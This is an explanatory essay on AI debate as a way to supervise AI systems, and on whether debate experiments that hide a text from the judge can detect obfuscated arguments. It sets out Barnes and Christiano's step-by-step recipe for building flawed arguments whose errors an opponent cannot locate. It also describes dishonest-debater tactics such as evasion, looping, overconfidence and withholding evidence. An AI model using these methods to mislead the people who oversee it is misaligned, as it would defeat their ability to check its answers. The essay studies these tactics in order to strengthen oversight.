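# Can debate experiments that hide a text from the judge test for obfuscated arguments?

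## AI debate and the stand-ins used for a weaker judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or is less capable than either of them decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train such systems. A debater is rewarded for winning, and the hope is that telling the truth wins. The wider problem of how to keep supervising AI reliably once it is more capable than its supervisors is called scalable oversight.

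To test debate, researchers have to imitate that gap between debaters and judge. The most common way is to let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. The judge then has less information than the debaters, which may or may not resemble being less able.

### Why supervision gets harder

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

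Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can still contribute. A person can show the machine how to do some tasks. There are others, such as making an oddly jointed robot do a backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done successfully. Still other tasks have answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, where even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. But if a second AI system points to a defect in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide whether the defect is real.

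### The debate game

In the simplest version of the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs have done. After training, they can give their answers without debating.

AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings. If the claim holds, a debater who lies can expect its opponent to expose the lie, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

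"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. The judge can decide this without hearing about beaches or about Alaska in summer. The full case for Bali is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one branch of it. When both debaters are strong, each steers towards the branch where its opponent is weakest, so the outcome on that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

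Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea exact. In this model, a procedure $H$ stands in for the human judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. A judge working alone computes $H(q)$ for a question $q$. A judge who checks one system's answer $x$ can settle whether some $x$ satisfies the judge, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. With an opponent who may reply $y$, the judge can settle whether some $x$ satisfies the judge whatever the reply, written $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further turn adds a quantifier. With polynomially many turns, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

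Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to an enormous number $x$, and how many there are up to $x/2$. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong. Bob names a bad half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until the disputed range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If $x$ is about $2^n$, the debate takes about $n$ rounds, and the judge's only other work is some addition and subtraction.

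Bob's part is much harder than the judge's, because in every round he has to know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can always find it. Real debaters have limits, which can lead to what Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument with very few flaws, and an equally able opponent cannot find them, although both know that the conclusion is wrong.

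The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, but experimenters usually assign the sides. The honest debater defends the correct answer and the dishonest debater an incorrect one, whatever either believes. Irving and colleagues justify this by noting that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would adopt it. Beating any liar is a demanding condition, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

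### Why experiments need a stand-in

In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so it was hard to arrange a debate between systems that outclassed a human judge. Irving and colleagues suggested instead giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". They built one such game, in which two programs see an image of a handwritten digit and reveal it one pixel at a time to a judge that is also a program. For human players they proposed using a photograph of a cat or a dog. They also mentioned a version that uses a Wikipedia page hidden from the judge and allows only one quoted word. The Wikipedia version is close to the hidden-text experiments that came later.

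The original reason for the substitute has since lost much of its force. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and reasonably expect lay judges to be at a general disadvantage against it. Another reason remains, which is that people want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, where nobody could tell whether the debate had reached the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore recommend starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The false answer must also be plausible, and the debate must be too short to fit a complete proof of the true one, or there is nothing to debate. The judge must be able to check some facts too, since debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin that only they have seen.

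Most of these experiments derive from sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her motivating example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that had learned a lot of medical knowledge and a lot of false information, and had no particular tendency to give accurate advice. Sandwiching places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help. For example, people who speak only English might try to train a model to translate into French.

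Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure. The non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with the results, and then the experts examine those results. If the non-experts were satisfied too soon, the experts catch the mistake before it does any harm. Bowman and colleagues also allowed a shortcut that nearly every debate experiment has taken since, using a dataset with recorded correct answers in place of the experts. These answers are called the ground truth, and success is usually measured by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches them. The shortcut saves money, but an answer key records only which answer is right, while an expert could also have identified the flaw in an argument for the wrong answer.

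Within this design, experimenters have handicapped the judge in several ways:

- Hidden text: the debaters read a passage and the judge sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal. Michael and colleagues did this with science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of long passages, because nobody can answer questions about an invented story from general knowledge.
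- A weaker model: a less capable language model judges more capable ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer.
- A non-expert human: a layperson judges a dispute in a specialist field. Irving and Askell suggested human experts as the debaters, while Carro and colleagues used AI debaters on subjects such as mirror life and exascale computing.
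- Limited time: the judge may look at the material but cannot get through it. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.
- Limited tools: the debaters can use software that the judge lacks, an arrangement explored by Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*.

Hiding a text from the judge creates an information asymmetry, while having a weaker model judge material that everyone can see creates a capability gap. Time limits and lay judges fall between the two, since a layperson lacks facts and may also lack the training to follow an argument about them. Some experiments combine these handicaps. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes tasks in which the judge is a weaker model and also cannot see the article under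 discussion, so results from those tasks alone don't show which handicap mattered.

### What debate competes against

Judge accuracy means little without a comparison. One of the two standard comparisons is direct answering, in which the judge answers with no debate or adviser. When the task has a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues run direct answering twice, once without the article and once with it. The first run measures the judge's unaided accuracy, and the second measures its accuracy when nothing is hidden.

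In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge questions a single adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser to argue for the correct answer half the time and for an incorrect one the other half. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which nobody contradicts a persuasive expert and the supervisor cannot check the expert's claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in ordinary chatbot use, is in much the same position as the judge.

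Consultancy is probably an easier baseline for debate to beat than direct answering. Kenton and colleagues note that the adviser in their own experiments must argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a poor source of help, so an improvement over consultancy may be due more to the weak adviser than to debate. They would consider a clear improvement over direct answering stronger evidence. They also test open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant would.

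### Three questions about hidden texts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives arguments for and against using a hidden text as a stand-in for lesser ability. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, and it gives a clear meaning to the idea that an AI system has reasons its supervisor lacks. But a future system will probably also reason and persuade better, and hiding a text doesn't reproduce that. Using weaker models as judges may capture more of the difference, but they may follow arguments too poorly for their verdicts to mean much. Kenton and colleagues would like the gap to come from several abilities at once. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls information asymmetry a poor proxy, partly because a sophisticated lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. Carro and colleagues hold that every available stand-in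 is imperfect, including their own. That seems right, but an imperfect stand-in may or may not be good enough for a given purpose. Testing for obfuscated arguments is an unusual purpose because such an argument has to defeat the opposing debater, and hiding the text from the judge doesn't weaken an opponent who has read it.

Judge accuracy cannot show whether any debate so far has contained an argument that nobody present could check. A judge may choose the wrong answer even when no argument has an unfindable flaw, because the honest debater overlooked a decisive quotation or the judge stopped reading too early. Geoffrey Irving, lead author on the 2018 proposal, has written that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's work were underpowered in various ways and could not detect the obfuscated arguments problem.

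An experiment could have ground truth and still reveal an obfuscated argument. The experimenter can know from an answer key or an independent proof that a conclusion is false, even when neither the experimenter nor anyone in the debate can name the step where the argument for it fails.

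## What an obfuscated argument is and what conditions produce it

Barnes and Christiano's account of obfuscated arguments grew out of debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used human debaters in place of AI systems to look for rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts who might lie. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the team tried hidden-text debates early on, in which the debaters had the whole text and the judge saw only limited quotations. The team then settled on puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation, partly because the puzzles depend on concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing, which the team thought debate would have to handle.

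In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Everyone could read the question, but the debaters understood more physics than the judge. The team looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. It aimed for judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

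### Changing the rules of debate

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers judged the transcripts. The crowdworkers rushed, so the team brought in better judges who could question the debaters. Debates still failed, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In later work the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

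The team dealt with most of the dishonest debaters' tactics by changing the rules:

- Evasion: dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. Under the new rules each debater split an answer into separate claims, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. Whoever won the last, narrow round won the debate.
- Misleading implications: true claims can add up to a false impression. Debaters could therefore also dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.
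- Ambiguity: one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one place and the ice alone in another. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made the statement, so that the copy doesn't know how the debate went on. Nobody can copy a person, so human players went back and replayed the debate, or called in a teammate who had read only the earlier part.
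- Looping: a dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same pointless question. Choosing the next claim now cost a small part of the debater's score. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is wins the payment back on reaching it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument never does.
- Overconfidence: if a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who simply picks the better answer will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The team replaced winning and losing with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

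These rules help an honest debater to corner an opponent, but the honest debater still has to know where the flaw is.

### An argument that its own author could not fault

The team met the remaining problem in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes playing both debaters. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so should squirt water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not point to the flaw.

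Since one person played both sides, the honest debater knew everything the dishonest one knew and was equally able. The example is still weak, because the argument is short, a better physicist might have found the mistake quickly, and the point about perpetual motion might have persuaded a judge anyway. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on persuading judges that way, because judges would then have to weigh two large arguments against each other, when debate is supposed to leave them with one small claim to check.

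By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. These arguments have so many steps that a simple search will probably miss the few flawed ones, and the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, where an error in any of its many steps would also be fatal. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably free of errors and the other says probably isn't. All the steps in the sound argument are correct, and so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one.

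In later theoretical work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as a strategy that takes the dishonest debater little computation but forces an honest opponent to solve a computationally intractable problem to win. Typically, the dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones.

Barnes and Christiano published three obfuscated arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree whose nodes are questions, each with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions beneath a node are supposed to establish the dishonest answer at that node. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking over every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

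They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. One already had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was expanded. At its leaves, where the branches end, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater there, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which the authors thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Small differences at the leaves still matter a great deal for the whole argument. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is $0.96^{30}$, or about 29%.

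### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for making obfuscated arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial, so that assuming it when it is false would help you to support your answer. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say.
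4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same again for the claims you now have to defend.

Suppose the answer is wrong. If the subclaim is false, that is the flaw. If the subclaim is true, the flaw must be in the step from the subclaim to the answer. An opponent who can't tell whether the subclaim is true has to guess whether to attack the subclaim or the step. Half the time the guess will be wrong, and the dishonest debater will be defending something true.

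Now suppose that the opponent attacks the inference ten times, and the dishonest debater adds a new subclaim each time. The claim left in dispute is that if all ten subclaims are true, the answer is right. That claim can be false only if all ten are true. If the subclaims are independent and each is 50% likely, the chance that all ten are true is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The dishonest debater has therefore almost certainly assumed something false, which makes a false conclusion easy to defend.

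Barnes and Christiano also give an exact version in formal logic, where "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each of them again. For example, "A" becomes "if B then A" and "if (if B then A), then A", where B is a new statement. Splitting both gives four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. Eight more rounds produce 1,024 statements, still with only one false. The dishonest debater doesn't know which one it is either, so revealing everything they know would not help the opponent find it.

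Obfuscated arguments about physics may be harder to build in practice, because claims about physics are not independent of each other. A comment published with *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a theoretical account of the problem, notes that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. That is easy in some number problems but may often be hard elsewhere, because a false story tends to contradict itself soon. If so, researchers might be able to work out in advance which subjects allow obfuscated arguments.

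### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime, but finding its two prime factors is extremely hard. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, reports that the number is composite, and proves the test reliable in two steps, first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X so that, as far as either side can tell, a prime factor is about as likely to lie below X as above it. The dishonest debater then also argues in two steps, first that there is no prime factor below X and then that there is none above it.

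The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest steps is false, but cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably answer that question for any X could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can also claim to know that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the example by dividing the possible factors into many intervals and having the dishonest debater claim that each one is empty. At most two of those claims are false, and the opponent may have to check every interval to find one.

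Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might be able to convince the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas the judge learns very little from a failure to find a factor. A judge could learn to distrust arguments like the one about factors. Barnes and Christiano believed their physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

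### What checking a few steps tells the judge

If the opponent can't say where the flaw is, the judge can still check some steps at random. Suppose that an argument has 100 steps and is either sound or contains exactly one flaw, and that the judge begins by giving each possibility 50%. The judge checks ten random steps and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always passes this check, and a flawed one passes it 90% of the time. The probability that the argument is sound is now

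$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53.$$

If the judge checks ten steps and finds no error, its confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to about 53%. To reach 90%, it would have to check 89 of the 100 steps, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

Random checks work much better when flaws are common. If a bad argument had 30 flawed steps out of 100, it would pass ten random checks only about 2% of the time, and ten clean checks would raise the judge's confidence in the argument to about 98%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

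When the honest debater must guess where the error is, a debate that narrows in on one claim has the same weakness as random checking. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's error. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar counting problem in which the debaters can count exactly over short ranges but must estimate over long ones, except for one long range whose total they know. Suppose Alice overstates this total by 8. She splits the excess evenly, so that her figures for both halves are only slightly above the estimates, and she does the same each time the range shrinks.

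Bob now has to guess which half to dispute, and each guess excludes about half of the remaining errors. After three guesses, he can expect about one error to remain in the disputed range. After ten, the chance that any remains is below 1%. In general, he will probably miss every error if the debate has many more rounds than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

### What limited debaters can establish

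The theorems that made debate look powerful do not allow for guessing. Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to extend the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may therefore be exponentially long.

The extension covers computations in which even one stage is too big to describe to the judge. Without cross-examination, a dishonest debater can describe the stage vaguely and fill in the details later to suit the opponent's attack. With it, the opponent can question earlier copies of the debater, so the debater must either commit to those details or contradict itself. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the error in an exponentially long argument.

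Barnes and Christiano did not expect real systems to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that an AI system's learned concepts would still let it navigate enormous arguments, but came to think this was too optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, can use randomness, and must reach the right verdict with high probability. Because the proof has polynomial length, Arthur never has to check one that is too long to write out.

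Barnes explained the connection to MA in an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021). If every step of an argument has to hold and neither debater has any idea where the flaw is, the second debater does no better than someone choosing branches at random. The debate is then equivalent to one prover and some coin tosses, as in MA. This is less clear when an argument offers alternative routes to its conclusion, and Barnes said the team was still not quite sure it had all the proofs right.

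In practice, debaters with limited computing power can still write out an argument in full and have it checked for mistakes by a model trained to imitate a human judge. The argument may be too long for an unaided person to understand, but it can be no longer than the debaters can write out. Researchers had hoped that a short debate could verify arguments far longer than that.

An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, and may trust them because they have worked many times before. Barnes and Christiano think an AI system that has learned such concepts could be in the same position. It could answer correctly, but an opponent could build a flawed argument whose structure doesn't match those concepts, so the concepts wouldn't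 help the system find the flaw.

The problem arises only if the honest side also has no good way to convince the judge. Every argument that a person could understand may be so long and awkward that the system can't reliably find errors in it. Or the system may be able to find errors in its own argument, but unable to convince the judge that it can.

### How much the physics debates established

Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that a dishonest debater can "often" create obfuscated arguments. A few months later Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had made up a number of such arguments, "eyeballed" them, and judged that someone who practised could become good at making them. She said that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than the one she was given, but in quantum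 physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether the team had tried showing the transcripts to other experts, the reply was "Not systematically".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same debates. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" and that debate will probably tend toward it in some settings. The debate about the pipes suggests that people can run into the problem without cryptography or other special constructions. But Barnes and Christiano did not measure how often the tactic works, how hard a competent opponent has to search before giving up, or whether judges confuse these arguments with honest ones. Their evidence makes it plausible that the problem occurs outside number theory, but gives little indication of how common it is.

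They also considered how to trust what a model has generalised from its training data when a debate cannot verify it, and in particular an approach called learning the prior. They wrote that this was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments". That remark does not address whether to test for obfuscation with people.

Barnes told Filan that it would be "really nice" for someone to test whether obfuscated arguments exist and whether people can distinguish them from honest ones. She warned that a negative result with human debaters might not be very convincing. People may be bad at inventing obfuscated arguments because they don't usually think that way, while debaters trained to do it could become very good at it. A positive result would be easier to interpret, since a trained system can probably learn to do whatever people can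 do with some practice.

### Four tests for an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano's description can be turned into four tests for an argument in an actual debate:

1. A flaw exists. The conclusion is false, and at least one step is false or does not follow.
2. The flaw is rare and local. Only a few of many steps are bad, and each failure belongs to a particular step.
3. An equally able opponent who knows the right answer cannot locate the flaw.
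4. The judge cannot tell the argument from a long argument that is sound.

Some deceptive arguments have no bad step, so the requirement that the flaw be local excludes them. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation that includes random noise. A dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step is plausible, even though the final result is extremely unlikely. Narrowing the debate to one step won't expose the trick, but the opponent can sometimes show that the simulation as a whole has gone wrong by pointing to a quantity that changes implausibly.

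The third test depends on how much effort the opponent may spend. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions weaker cases in its authors' replies to comments, where a debater gives the best answer it has found so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can usually win these. In factoring, a little extra work hardly helps, because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is very wide. An experimenter should therefore give both sides comparable time and computing power. The opponent's silence isn't enough to pass the test, because the opponent may not have looked.

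An argument can pass the fourth test even if the opponent finds it suspicious, as long as the opponent can't explain the suspicion to the judge. The RSA-2048 argument passes the first three tests if neither debater can find the factors, but it probably fails the fourth, given the authors' doubts about it.

### Concealed evidence and arguments the judge cannot follow

A dishonest debater can also win by concealing evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a model in which both debaters know every fact about the world and take turns revealing facts to a judge, who will consider only a limited number of them.

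Suppose that the right answer is "yes" only if ten facts all hold, that they do all hold, and that each debater may reveal five. The judge considers each unrevealed fact as likely to hold as not. The honest debater reveals five of the ten, and the dishonest debater uses every turn on something irrelevant. Five facts remain unknown to the judge, who therefore puts the chance of "yes" at 1 in 32. Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which the dishonest debater reveals an alarming fact and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fact that explains it away. In both cases the honest debater knows what to say but has too few turns to say it. Likewise, if a debater leaves out a decisive sentence from a hidden text, an opponent who has read the text can quote it.

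In other debates the opponent finds the flaw but the judge cannot follow the explanation. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean and may well get this wrong. Still, Alice has named the step at which she thinks the proof fails, and the debaters can keep breaking that step down until the judge can check a single inference.

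More turns or a better-trained judge would do little against an obfuscated argument. Extra turns help only if there are enough to cover most of the steps, and a judge with all of the debaters' abilities still could not find the flaw. By contrast, more turns would help an honest debater who has too little space, and a judge with more training could follow the dispute about the lemma.

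## How hiding a source text makes the judge dependent on the debaters

A judge who cannot see a text has to learn about it from debaters who want to win. Most experiments that put judges in this position take their texts from QuALITY (short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), where most passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Crowdworkers read each passage in full and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the passage. Those with unlimited time also picked the most tempting wrong answer, known in the dataset as the best distractor.

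These records let experimenters choose questions that are easy for someone who has read the story and hard for someone who hasn't. Michael and colleagues at New York University used questions that every unhurried reader got right and most hurried readers got wrong. They left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. For each question, they offered only two answers, the correct one and the best distractor.

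### One debate from question to verdict

One of their debates was about "The Cool War", a comic story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, and an American, Colonel James, have surgery to look like each other. Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the judge had to choose between two explanations for the sale. The correct answer was that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the distractor was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% probability.

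The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations in yellow so the judge knew they were word for word from the story, but anything else a debater wrote could be false.

The honest debater quoted a passage in which the arrested Cubans claim that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." That sounds like a plain statement of his motive, and the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer. The judge also complained that the honest debater hadn't mentioned weapons, although one of the quotations did.

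In the next round the honest debater pointed out this mistake, quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and explained that he needed a stolen ambulance to change places with James. The dishonest debater kept arguing from the Cold War alliance between Russia and Cuba. The judge admitted the misreading, moved to 60% for the correct answer, and asked how exactly Pashkov had framed anyone.

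The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov left an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge had asked the dishonest debater for a longer extract from the sale, and the part that fitted within the limit happened to show Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge stopped there with 99% on the correct answer and said that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the honest debater's evidence.

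After each round the judge could stop or pay for another. The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t,$$

where $p$ is the probability finally given to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and stops at 99% scores about −0.11 if right and about −6.7 if wrong. The charge for continuing matters because, in a debate without end, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story and the judge would no longer be at a disadvantage. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. Michael and colleagues ranked the players by average score but paid judges by the hour.

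The same question was also tested in a consultancy, where a consultant defended the wrong answer with twice as much space per turn. The judge was suspicious, asked what a dishonest person would cite for the other answer, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant mentioned the arrests but described them as the capture of Pashkov's partners. After eleven speeches, the judge still had not seen the passage about the invoice in the car and ended the session 60% confident in the wrong answer, adding that evidence might still be hidden.

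Neither judge had read the story, so neither could have known to ask about an invoice. In the debate, however, a debater who had read the story had a reason to bring up the invoice.

### The New York University results

Michael and colleagues collected data from 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. In some sessions GPT-4, then a leading language model, replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human.

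| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters quoting as much as the rules allowed could reveal at most 1.8% of a story in one round. By the end of a human debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in human consultancy, yet debate judges did better. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust a consultant's unsupported claims, so consultants have to rely on quotations, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

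The study had no condition in which judges answered alone, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, which suggests that few judges felt able to guess. By the study's estimate, even a perfect procedure would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some QuALITY questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct.

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is only narrowly statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). The researchers introduced consultancy in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July, so the mix of participants differed between conditions. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained just significant ($p = 0.0487$). Judges were also overconfident, since those who finished a human debate at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Confident mistakes lower the score heavily, and the average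 score in human debate was −0.89, only a little better than the −1 a judge could get by declaring 50% at the start and stopping. In the other three conditions, the average score was below −1.

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated quotations it had already used, compared with 3% for people. In its debate about "The Cool War", both copies repeatedly brought up Pashkov's line about disturbances. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants deceived their judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the correct answer than when it defended a wrong one, perhaps because they never caught it in a lie and so remained unsure.

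Michael and colleagues compare only two kinds of debater, GPT-4 and students. They take the comparison as a sign that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. But GPT-4 and the students differ in more than skill. As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may be why it lied badly.

### Where the judges went wrong

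The researchers read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and labelled each with one or more causes of the error.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The question rests on a false assumption, or its marked answer is wrong | 4% | 13% |
| Judge misses a clear argument from the honest debater | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest debater plays to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
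| Judge stops after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge misreads the question | 4% | 17% |
| Judge decides on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% |
| Judge changes sides and stops at once | 4% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuade the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge cannot get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest debater fails to present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Honest debater says something false and the opponent or judge exposes it | 4% | 8% |
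| Debate is hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |
| Honest debater does not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Question turns on slight differences in meaning | 0% | 8% |
| Correct answer is only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% |

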